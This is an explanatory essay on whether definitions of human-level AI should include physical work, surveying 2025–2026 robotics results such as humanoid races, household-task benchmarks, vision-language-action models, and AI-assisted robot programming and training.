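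Tan and Jaiswal also expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until an AI system has successfully operated a robot in uncontrolled, real-world conditions for a long time, since no test of AGI is generally accepted. Marcus and Brundage are two exceptions, because they agreed to accept success at tasks that need no robot as strong evidence of generality.

### People who cannot move, and changes that come first

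The children with spinal muscular atrophy who did well on Raven's matrices could not carry a cup across a room, but nobody would call their intelligence below human level. It therefore seems unfair to hold the lack of a working body against a machine. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a related complaint from disability advocates that standard intelligence tests ignore how disabled people perform in a broader social context. A paralysed woman who runs her household well by telling an assistant what to do would fail the coffee test, because it forbids physical help.

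A defender of the employment test can answer that it was never meant to rate individuals. No one can do all 22 jobs, so a healthy professor would fail it too. This is fair, but it means that "human-level" describes the range of work people collectively do, not any one person's intelligence. Someone who hears that AI is still below human level may wrongly conclude that it reasons worse than people do.

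A standard that includes plumbing may also hide large changes in office work and research. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the first machine to equal people at every skill would in practice be far better than them at many. AI might therefore transform law, programming and science years before a robot could fix any leaking pipe. Under this standard, AI would not count as human-level during those years.

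Nilsson partly avoided this problem by measuring a fraction, which can rise gradually. But if the more than 1,500 jobs all count equally, a machine that did everything mathematicians do would raise the score by less than 0.07 percentage points. Weighting the jobs by wages or by number of workers would change the result, and someone would have to choose the weights.

Leaving physical work out of the definition of human-level AI can mislead people too. If machines did all office work cheaply while roofers, nurses and cleaners went to work as before, many people would find it strange to hear that AI could now do what humans do.

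The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, raises a different difficulty for tests based on jobs. New technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it. Dishwashing, for example, is one of the jobs on Nilsson's list. A dishwashing machine sprays the plates inside a closed box, so it needs no hands or skill with a sponge, though someone still has to load it. Machines can therefore do a larger share of work without any robot becoming better at handling things.

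### A disagreement about use and about fact

People disagree partly because they want a definition for different purposes. *Beyond the Turing Test* suggests asking whether AI can "hold down a job" instead of whether it can think. Rodney Brooks also finds it unclear what an AGI would have to do, and he turns to examples of agents that do real work. Both approaches suit someone who wants to know how AI will affect employment. A government planning for its care homes needs a standard that includes lifting, washing and dressing people, but the head of a mathematics department doesn't need one.

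People who agree about the purpose can still disagree about how much work is physical, or how long robots will lag behind other AI. The reader who gave the GDP figure on Second Thoughts also questioned the blog's claim that highly capable robots would follow "within a few years at most" once AI could do most knowledge work. The blog's author expected this because robot software was already improving quickly, AI that could do knowledge work would speed it up further, and the prospect of success would attract enormous investment. The author admitted that this was "all handwaving" and was especially unsure about progress in hardware.

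If the author is right, including physical work in the definition delays the date of human-level AI by only a few years, so the choice of definition hardly matters for many purposes. The delay would be decades if capable robots take that much longer to develop.

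## Why robots run well and handle objects badly

How far robots lag behind people depends on the physical skill. In August 2026, a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The next day the same model won the final in 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Eight months earlier, robots in a trial of household tasks, such as turning a sock inside out, succeeded about half the time.

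### Records on the track

Running robots have improved quickly. The winning time for 1,500 metres fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds in 2025 to 2 minutes 22 seconds in 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports the 400-metre result.

| Distance | Winning robot, August 2026 | Men's world record |
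|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |

The robots could not stop nearly as well as they ran. Several sprinters in the 100-metre final, including the winner, hit a padded barrier beyond the finish line. Staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of them away on stretchers. In ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a mechanical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the 8.86-second run a significant milestone, but he thought it would be harder for a robot to stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and carry on after a mistake.

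Obstacles slowed the robots considerably. The winner of the 400-metre obstacle race took 4 minutes 11 seconds (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*), more than six times as long as the winner on the flat. In Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that built Tiangong Ultra, gave current humanoids 60 points out of 100. He thought the other 40 depended on finely tuned control that stays stable for a long time.

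In April 2026 a robot called Lightning beat the human record for the half marathon, finishing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. It also ran into a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to stand it back up. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), the organisers say that only 38 percent of the entries ran autonomously, while people piloted the rest remotely. All the robots followed a course their teams had rehearsed. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, thought the main achievement was cooling the motors for that long. He said the fastest robots had huge hip and knee motors but small, light arms, a design that suits running better than housework.

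Rodney Brooks dismissed the race as a publicity stunt. He argued that when people see a robot do one thing well, they assume it is as generally competent as a person who could do the same. Someone who runs a fast half marathon can almost certainly walk through a crowd and open a gate, but we can't assume the same of Lightning.

### Stairs and doors

For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked two engineers whether their best-known humanoids could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Jonathan Hurst, whose company, Agility Robotics, makes Digit, answered, "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, did not think the problem was totally solved.

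Both robots can probably manage a particular staircase or door, but managing any staircase or door is harder. Doors are awkward because they combine moving the whole body with handling an object. The robot has to grip and twist the handle hard, but its hand tends to slip off if it doesn't pull along the door's arc. If the door closes by itself, the robot must also hold it open while walking through.

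### Learning to run in simulation

Engineers used to design a robot's steps by hand, with equations that treated its leg as an upside-down pendulum. They now mostly use reinforcement learning in a simulator:

1. Engineers build a simulated copy of the robot, including the weight of each part and the strength of each motor.
2. Many times a second, a neural network receives the copy's joint angles, tilt and speed, and chooses the next movement of each joint.
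3. A program scores each attempt, adding points for moving forward and subtracting them for falling.
4. The program adjusts the network so that movements that scored well become more likely.
5. After a huge number of attempts, engineers transfer the network to the real robot.

Falls in the simulator do no damage, but real robots with conventional motors used to break when they fell. Sangbae Kim of MIT says this is why earlier attempts at reinforcement learning failed. Kim developed electric motors that give way a little on impact, and from about 2016 motors of this type made legged robots much more durable.

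Running suits simulation because engineers know in advance almost everything that affects it. They have the robot's exact weight and dimensions, and a running track is hard, flat and still. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is likewise simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything."

### Soapy glasses and crumpled towels

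An object in a robot's hand does do something, and what it does depends on properties the robot usually doesn't know. Suppose a robot holds a 300-gram glass between two fingers. The glass weighs about 3 newtons, and friction has to support all of it. If each finger presses with force N, and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and glass, the robot keeps hold of the glass only if

2 × μ × N ≥ 3 newtons.

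If the coefficient of friction between a dry glass and a robot's fingers is 0.5, each finger must press with 3 newtons. If soap reduces the coefficient to 0.1, each finger needs 15. A robot trained only on simulated dry glasses would drop the soapy one, and a robot that always pressed with 15 newtons might crush a paper cup. Engineers can vary the friction during training, but the robot must still work out the value for the glass it is holding. A person can tell when the grip is too weak by feeling the glass begin to slip, but most robots have no sense of touch.

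Soft objects are even harder to simulate than rigid ones because they change shape. A wooden block can rest on only six sides, but a towel can bunch up in countless ways. A simulator has to represent the towel as a mesh of many small pieces and calculate where its folds touch, catch and slide over one another. More detail makes the simulation slower, which is a serious drawback when training requires a huge number of attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, emphasizes the difficulty of transferring skills from simulation to real machines.

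Many companies therefore teach robots to handle objects through demonstrations on real hardware. An operator controls the robot remotely and repeats the task many times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings.

### Fifteen household tasks

The roboticist Benjie Holson was disappointed by the first robot games in 2025, because he thought people wanted robots to do chores. That September he published fifteen tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, after demonstrating them himself. A robot has to do each task by itself, in an uncut video at normal speed, and may take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

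He chose tasks slightly beyond what robots could do at the time. Robots that learned from demonstrations could not sense touch or measure force at the wrist, and they could do little with their fingers except open and close them. He guessed from videos that they were accurate to between 1 and 3 centimetres. These abilities were enough for folding towels, but he expected them to be inadequate for using a key or buttoning a shirt.

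Three and a half months later, the startup Physical Intelligence published its results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

| Group | Holson's tasks, from bronze to gold | Tasks the company's robots did |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob; self-closing push door; self-closing pull door | Pull door |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt; turn a sock inside out; hang up a dress shirt | T-shirt and sock |
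| Tools | Clean a window; make a peanut butter sandwich; use a key | All three |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks; use a dog-waste bag; peel an orange | Bag (and the orange, but with a tool) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter; wash peanut butter off the robot's own hand; wash a greasy pan | All three |

That makes ten tasks, the same number Understanding AI counts. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* gives eleven, perhaps because it includes the orange. Holson told the magazine that he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half.

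### How the robots learned them

Physical Intelligence used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Google DeepMind introduced this kind of model in 2023. Engineers train these models in three stages.

The engineers begin with a model that has already learned from text and images, much of it from the internet. It can already recognise a teapot and has information about what people do with one, so it doesn't have to learn this from robot recordings. They then train it on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. For each moment in a recording, the model receives the camera images and predicts the robot's next movement, and the training program adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to the real movement. This produces a general robot model, which in the company's case was called π0.6. Finally,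 the engineers fine-tune the model by continuing the same training on demonstrations of one task, such as turning a sock inside out.

Fine-tuning took less than nine hours of data for most tasks. The sock task needed about eight hours, from 176 successful demonstrations averaging nearly three minutes each.

On average, the fine-tuned robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and made 72 percent "task progress", a measure of how far they got. If every success counts as full progress, the failed attempts got about 42 percent of the way on average. On almost all the tasks, the robots took four to ten times as long as a person.

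The company also tested how much the middle stage of training mattered. It fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, which had learned from text and images but had no previous training on robots. This model never completed any of the tasks, and its average progress was 9 percent. The robot evidently needed broad experience of moving things, in addition to general knowledge of objects such as socks and a few hours of practice on one task.

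The company made some of the tasks easier. Under Holson's rules, someone drops the keys into the robot's hand, and the robot must find the right key and turn it without putting the keys down. The company's robot instead picked up its key from a table. Some of its robots were also fixed in place, though the company doubted that wheels would have made those tasks harder.

### What robots have learned since

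Holson published fifteen harder tasks in January 2026, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, opening a granola bar, turning to page 67 of a paperback, and helping a person carry a coffee table through a door. The hardest may be putting on a duvet cover within 46 minutes. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. The Figure humanoid that tidied unfamiliar homes made beds, but Holson's version also requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

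Robots had also not yet completed some tasks from the original list as of January. None had peeled an orange without a tool, hung up the dress shirt or gone through the self-closing push door, and none had used the key under Holson's original rules.

Robots have improved faster at learning from little instruction. In August 2026 the company Generalist released GEN-1.5, a model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model keeps the demonstration in its 30-second working memory and needs no further training. According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, the model succeeded 59 percent of the time on ten simple tasks, and brief training on five minutes of data raised this to 83 percent.

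Skild AI reported that its model, S1, could follow a single video of an unfamiliar task lasting up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant or making pancakes. S1 succeeded at about 66 percent of the steps, compared with 9 percent for a similar system, according to NVIDIA, which supplies some of Skild's technology. If each step had a 66 percent chance of success and one failure ruined the task, a robot would complete a five-step task about 13 percent of the time and a ten-step task less than 2 percent of the time. S1 may do better because it can recover from some errors.

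These results are a big advance on eight hours of demonstrations for one sock. But the tasks GEN-1.5 learned were simple, and a system that learns a task quickly may still not do it reliably.

### Is the problem a lack of data?

Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to scarce data. People have written a great deal about mathematics, but hardly anyone writes down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can fully explain it in words. The model with no previous robot training made only 9 percent progress, which is good evidence for this view.

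A rough calculation shows how scarce the data might be. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, each averaging about three quarters of a word. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 words an hour. Reading all that text would therefore take

15 trillion tokens × 0.75 words ÷ 15,000 words per hour = 750 million hours.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Generalist trained its earlier model GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of physical activity. By this measure, the language models had about 1,500 times as much data.

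The answer changes completely if the data is measured in bytes. At about 4 bytes per token, Meta's text comes to 60 terabytes. A robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte a day, so half a million hours of recordings could take up about 21,000 terabytes, or 350 times as much as the text. Most of those bytes would be nearly useless for learning, because one video frame of a kitchen counter looks much like the next. Robot data therefore lacks variety more than volume. A robot needs to have handled many kinds of sock, lid and bag, and neither hours nor bytes measure this well.

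GEN-1 had learned from half a million hours of activity, about 23 times the 22,000 hours that a five-year-old has been awake. Yet Holson compares the dexterity of current robots to a three-year-old's. This suggests that a better way of learning could make up for some of the missing data. A shortage of data could still explain the robots' poor dexterity, since language models also need far more text than children do.

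Companies are finding cheaper ways to collect recordings. According to The Robot Report, Generalist trained the base version of GEN-1 without any robot data, using recordings from low-cost devices that people wore during everyday activities. Sacra, however, says some of the data came from robots. GEN-1 could then learn a new task from about an hour of robot demonstrations. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reported its high success rate in April. If lack of data is the main problem, results should keep improving as companies collect more, and so far they have. But Holson estimates that each step toward coping with new objects and surroundings takes about ten times as much data.

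### Hands without feeling

Brooks gave a different explanation in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argued that human hands depend on a rich sense of touch, and that robots can't acquire the same skill from video, which doesn't record what the hand feels. The palm and fingers of a human hand have about 17,000 nerve fibres that respond to touch. Holson says touch sensors for robots are expensive, delicate and far behind cameras.

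Physical Intelligence's results are evidence against the strongest form of Brooks's argument. Its robots spread peanut butter and inserted a key without force sensors. Holson had thought both tasks would require them, and he admits he was wrong. A camera on the robot's wrist shows how far the knife bends and how much the bread squashes, and the model can judge the force from that.

Touch may still matter for speed. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compares a robot to someone pushing a chair with a car. At a crawl, the driver can control where the chair goes just by controlling where the car goes. At higher speeds, the force of the contact matters. Engineers have long known how to make a robot arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target, so that

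force = stiffness × distance from the target.

If a robot's hand is 1 centimetre off target and its stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre, it pushes with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag of flour. At 100 newtons per metre, it pushes with 1 newton. The softer setting is safer for an egg but too weak for a tight jar lid, so the robot has to choose the right stiffness for each contact. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledges that vision-language-action models basically learn to move from one position to another. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks this approach is "doomed to fail" because the models don't learn the physics of force from the start.

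Agrawal's account fits the trial, in which robots without force sensors did many delicate tasks but took several times as long as people. The operators could also have caused the slowness, since a robot that imitates slow demonstrations will be slow. Park's prediction looks too pessimistic after the improvements of 2026, although these models could still reach a limit on fast or forceful work.

The shape of the hand also matters, and the evidence for this is clearer. Physical Intelligence's robot failed at two tasks that no amount of data would have helped with. It could not hang up the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve, and it could not peel an orange with the gripper alone.

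### Failures that add up

Most useful jobs consist of many steps, and the chance of failure grows with each one. A robot that succeeds at 99 percent of steps and cannot correct its mistakes completes a 10-step job 90 percent of the time and a 100-step job only 37 percent of the time.

A running robot also takes many steps, but it can usually correct a small stumble on the next one. Even in McGeer's walking machine, which had no controller, disturbances mostly died out within a few steps. Mistakes in handling objects are often harder to correct. A robot that drops an egg or tears a bag can't undo the damage, and one that pulls a shirt the wrong way may make the tangle worse.

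Longer jobs also require memory. A robot cleaning a kitchen has to keep track of which surfaces it has wiped. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory method for tasks that last more than ten minutes. Its model can now retain information for up to 15 minutes by writing text summaries of what it has observed, but some jobs, such as assembling kitchen cabinets, take hours.

The machines themselves are also unreliable. Unitree's G1, a common humanoid, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs 10 minutes to cool down. Some of Agility's robots began to fall whenever they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until a cable came loose. Such failures delay the sale of robots for every kind of work, so they are a better explanation for the small number of robots in use than for the gap between running and handling.

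### A deeper difference?

Robots are clumsy with objects but have become superhuman at running. Since running is also movement, the clumsiness doesn't confirm that movement differs in kind from thought. Running is also a problem for the evolutionary explanation, under which older skills should be harder for robots, because running is much older than folding shirts.

Robots do well when they move a body that engineers know precisely over ground that stays still, and badly when they have to handle unfamiliar objects. Handling depends partly on knowledge about the objects. Someone picking up a bag of crisps, a pillow or a full glass approaches each differently before touching it. Handling therefore requires more cognition than running, which may be why models trained on text and images help with it. That knowledge isn't enough by itself, as the model that made 9 percent progress showed.

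The explanations are compatible. The data explanation has the best support for tasks that a robot's hands can physically do, because Physical Intelligence got a very different result when it changed the training. The company did not run a similar comparison with and without touch sensors, so the importance of touch is much less certain.

### Putting a person at the controls

In Tim Tyler's test, a person tries the same chore by operating the robot remotely, which helps show whether a failure comes from the robot's body or its control. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, makes a similar argument against people who blame the hardware, saying that a robot under human control is already "incredibly capable".

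Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a public event in 2024, apparently under remote control. Understanding AI concluded that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software wasn't. Physical Intelligence's trial gives more detailed evidence, because operators recorded demonstrations by doing the tasks through the robot. They turned the sock inside out 176 times with the robot's gripper, so the hardware alone can't explain why the robot later failed to do it by itself. The hardware did prevent success with the dress shirt, because no operator could have fitted the gripper into the sleeve.

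The test also bears on Brooks's argument about touch. Standard remote-control equipment gives operators little or no sense of what the robot's hand touches, but they can still do many chores by sight, so touch is not strictly necessary for those chores. However, the operators have decades of experience with their own hands, and can guess how hard a knife is pressing from how it bends. A robot without touch might never acquire that experience.

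The test has other limits. A person supplies sight, common sense and planning along with motor control, so success doesn't show which of these the robot lacks. Failure doesn't show that the robot's body is inadequate, because an operator who can't move its fingers separately may fail at something its hand could do. Holson thinks the remote controls probably limited the 1-to-3-centimetre precision he saw in 2025 more than the models did. A few minutes of success also don't show that the body would last through a working day. Researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser universities built a system for controlling a humanoid's whole body, and the robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes.

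This method works least well for running, because nobody could react fast enough to balance a sprinting robot by hand. People piloted most of the robots in the Beijing half marathon, but they steered the robots rather than choosing the force in each joint. The method is most useful for slow chores, which are also the tasks robots do worst.

### Driverless cars

Cars have passed the same test for more than a century, because people can drive them perfectly well. Engineers building driverless cars already had a good enough body and mainly had to add sensors and control. That still took a long time. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had cars on public roads in 2009. In 2015 the head of the project said he was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

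According to Understanding AI, Waymo has broadly succeeded in making a car that crashes less than human drivers do, at least where it operates. Around September 2026, Waymo had robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody could buy a fully self-driving car or ride in one outside a few urban areas. Barriers to wider use include legal opposition, the need to obtain and maintain enough cars, and, perhaps the biggest, the enormous number of rare situations that are difficult for a driverless car to handle.

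Household robots may develop in the same way. Even after a machine becomes safer than people at a physical task in ordinary conditions, rare situations can delay its wider use for years. A home robot would meet unusual situations all the time, because every household keeps different things in different places.

Driving is easier than housework in one important way, because a car has to avoid touching almost everything except the road, while a robot doing chores has to touch things constantly. But a robot that drops a plate is much less likely to kill someone than a car that runs a red light, so people might accept home robots that make more mistakes. Home robots can also use learning methods that didn't exist in 2009. Roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, quoted in Understanding AI, think robots' handling of objects in 2026 feels like self-driving in 2015, when demonstrations were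 impressive but most of the work on rare situations remained.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. After seeing how quickly Physical Intelligence did his tasks, he lowered his estimate to at least six. He still expects a long delay between a successful video and a product, because a robot that can turn one sock inside out may fail with another sock, on a different table, under different lighting.

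## Whether intellectual progress carries over to robots

Holson's estimate of at least six years for home robots may be too long if AI that reasons well also speeds up robotics. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to do nearly all office work by 2032. If capable robots follow by 2035, leaving physical work out of the definition of human-level AI makes the date only three years earlier. If they take until 2060, the gap is 28 years, and the forecaster would need separate forecasts for intellectual and physical work rather than a single date.

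Better reasoning in AI could improve robots in three ways. A reasoning model can plan a task while another model controls the movements. A general model can write the software that operates a robot. AI can also write the scoring rules, simulators and control programs used to train robots to move.

### A planner that directs another model

Google DeepMind (2025) released its first two Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, both built on its general model, Gemini 2.0. One was a vision-language-action model, which controlled the robot's movements. The other, Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"), understood space better than ordinary Gemini.

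In later versions, the ER model became a planner. It processes the request and the camera images, then sends the action model one plain-language instruction at a time, such as to put the rain jacket in the suitcase. It then uses the images to determine when that step is finished.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports an experiment on how much the planner matters. Google DeepMind's researchers gave two-armed robots eight long tasks, including packing a suitcase and putting blocks in a drawer in nine steps. They kept the action model the same and compared two planners: Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, and ER 1.5, which had extra training in reasoning about physical scenes.

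| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model failing to do the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Failures fell by 22.5 points, and better planning accounts for 16.5 of those. Movement failures also fell even though the action model was the same, perhaps because it received clearer instructions.

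If these were the chances of failing at each step and the robot could never recover, it would finish a nine-step job 0.5 percent of the time with the first planner and 11 percent with the second. With flawless planning and timing, it would still finish only 43 percent of the time, because the action model would fail at 9 percent of the steps. Real robots can recover from some mistakes, but better planning alone can't prevent failures in movement.

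The experiment also doesn't show that every kind of intellectual progress would help robots. ER 1.5 did better because of training aimed at physical scenes. When the researchers let both models reason for longer on tests of physical understanding, ER 1.5 improved clearly, and much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

ER 2, the July 2026 planner, is based on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) compares it with its April predecessor, ER 1.6. Each planner directed the action models of a real robot and a simulated one, as well as a person operating a robot remotely. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) gives the scores from the company's chart.

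| What carried out the instructions | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person using remote control | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| Action model on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| Action model in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

This resembles Tim Tyler's test, because a person controls the robot's movement while ER 2 does the planning. ER 2 fell 26 points short of a perfect score, so planning probably causes many of the failures, though the remote controls may cause some. The score was 14 points lower when the robot's own action model replaced the person. The difference was 15 points with ER 1.6, so the better planner helped the person and the robot about equally. Movement doesn't account for all of the difference, because, as Utomo points out, a person can also make sense of a vague instruction.

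Tasks that need almost no planning show the difficulty of movement more directly. Gemini Robotics 2, the action model released with ER 2, succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in, using the same robot and five-fingered hand. Both plans have a single step, but screwing a bulb in means keeping it aligned while turning it. The model tied a rubbish bag in 44 percent of attempts and used a dustpan successfully in 32 percent. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, acknowledged that the model's speed and precision needed to improve. Google DeepMind released a successor in November, which InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) describes as an attempt to improve dexterity, reliability and learning speed.

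Some researchers have dropped the separate action model. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tests GPT-6, a general model from OpenAI, at handling objects by letting it act, look at the result and act again. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chose where a robot's hands, torso and wheeled base should go as the robot threw away rubbish, took a cup from a cabinet, went through a door and pushed a chair. This is more direct evidence than a better planner that intellectual progress carries over to robots, because a general model did work that had required a model trained on robot recordings. But these are case studies, and a few successes don't establish how often the model would succeed.

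### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude could help people program a four-legged robot (*Project Fetch*, 2025). It randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Both teams had to make the robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then with software they wrote themselves, and finally with no one steering.

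The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The other team struggled with this for so long that the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. With two teams and a single day, the experiment was too small to measure Claude's benefit precisely.

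Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated much of the experiment without the teams. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest. These are the times for the four tasks that both human teams had completed:

| Who did the programming | Time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 181 minutes |
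| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 (average of three trials) | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

In 2025, Opus 4.1 working alone got stuck on connecting to the robot. Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics between that attempt and the later gain, which Ilie and colleagues attribute to general progress. The gain is therefore good evidence that this progress carries over to programming robots.

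Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked it toward the starting point, but controlled it poorly. People using the controller had learned to control the ball after some practice, by watching it drift and correcting the next push. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience then wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was physically capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do the same with more time and supporting software.

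The robot could already walk, and none of the tasks required anyone to work out how it should move its legs. The model wrote software for it about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude, but the experiment didn't test whether the model could teach a robot to walk.

### AI that writes the training

The third route does reach movement. Engineers have found it hard to write scoring rules for reinforcement learning that produce the behaviour they want. A system called Eureka gave this job to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023:

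1. GPT-4 writes several scoring programs for a task.
2. A simulated robot trains with each of them.
3. GPT-4 receives the results and writes new versions of the best program.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka's scoring rules were as good as human experts' in 83 percent of 29 simulated settings. One of the tasks was spinning a pen between the fingers. GPT-4 wrote only code, and the skill came from trial and error in the simulator. So a model that reasons in text can improve movement without controlling a robot, at least where the simulator is good enough.

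A follow-up, DrEureka, also automated the choice of how much to vary conditions such as friction in the simulator, which helps a skill learned there work on a real robot. These methods need many full training runs. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* instead has a model rewrite the robot's control program after each attempt. This takes much less time and computation but performs worse on tasks that benefit from long training.

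AI agents have since taken on more of the research. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent ran experiments to improve a simulated four-legged robot's walking. It also handled simulator start-up faults and managed four graphics chips at once. *SimEX* (2026), from Amazon, has agents do robotics research in a simulator because control programs written in one go often work well only when people supply ready-made functions for seeing, planning a path and gripping.

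In *RoboBuilder* (2026), four coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, designed entire robots. They also proposed corrections to the simulator, which took effect only if they passed an automatic check. The researchers built every physical robot, ran every test and judged every result from video, so building and testing still proceeded at human speed.

Simulators model a hard running track much better than a crumpled towel, so AI-written training should help most with movements that robots already do well, such as running. It would help with laundry if AI agents could also build a good enough simulation of cloth.

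### The argument that robots will soon follow

Second Thoughts forecast that capable robots would soon follow knowledge-work AI, citing progress in robot software, AI's help with research, and investment. The forecast holds only if everything else robots need can also be ready within a few years.

Progress in robot software depends on physical data. Google DeepMind (2026) trained two generations of an on-device model to control robots that were new to it. As the hours of data per task increased, the newer model's success rate on a robot called SO101 rose from 6.7 to 53.3 percent, while the older model's rose from zero to 6.7 percent. On another robot, Dexmate, the newer model's rate rose from 24.4 to 75.6 percent and the older model's from 13.3 to 33.3 percent. The newer model learned far more from the same amount of data, as we would expect if intellectual progress carries over to robots.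 But with the least data it failed most of the time on both robots, so people still had to collect more.

AI's help with research runs into the time that physical trials take. If trials take up a fraction p of a project and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ s) times faster.

Suppose AI speeds up everything except the robot trials 19 times, as in Project Fetch. If trials originally took up half of the project's time, the whole project goes only 1.9 times faster. If they took up a tenth, it goes 6.8 times faster. Simulation therefore matters a great deal, because it can replace many of the trials on real robots. Google DeepMind ran over 90 percent of its test episodes for Gemini Robotics 1.5 in a simulator, after checking that the simulator ranked models in much the same order as tests on real robots did, but it still needed real robots for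 the final evaluation.

Buying more robots can shorten trials too, because a hundred robots can gather as much data in an hour as one gathers in four days. It helps less with faults that appear only with wear, such as the loose cable that made Agility's robots fall after thousands of steps. An AI engineer might diagnose such a fault in minutes, but only after the robots had walked far enough for it to appear. According to Understanding AI, Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to deployed robots in less than ten years. Brooks was describing human engineers, and AI might shorten the delay considerably, but he attributed it to learning how a method fails when a robot works alone in the real world.

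Setting up a robot for a particular workplace is another cost. According to Understanding AI, the purchase price has usually been well under half the cost of putting a robot to work. For example, a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse needed new training for every product added to the shelves, though the company said this took only five minutes. Much of the set-up is programming and planning, which general models already speed up, so this part of the delay should shrink.

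The argument that intellectual progress carries over to robots is therefore fairly strong for software but weak for reliability. Robots that can do most chores in a demonstration could plausibly follow within a few years. The same confidence is harder to justify for robots that do those chores unattended for months in homes their makers have never seen.

### How fast factories could build robots

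Even a perfect robot program is of little use without robots to run it. Epoch AI estimated how many robots a year the world could be producing by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027 because robots had suddenly become useful for most manual work.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Clearly or probably achievable rate, end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
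| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
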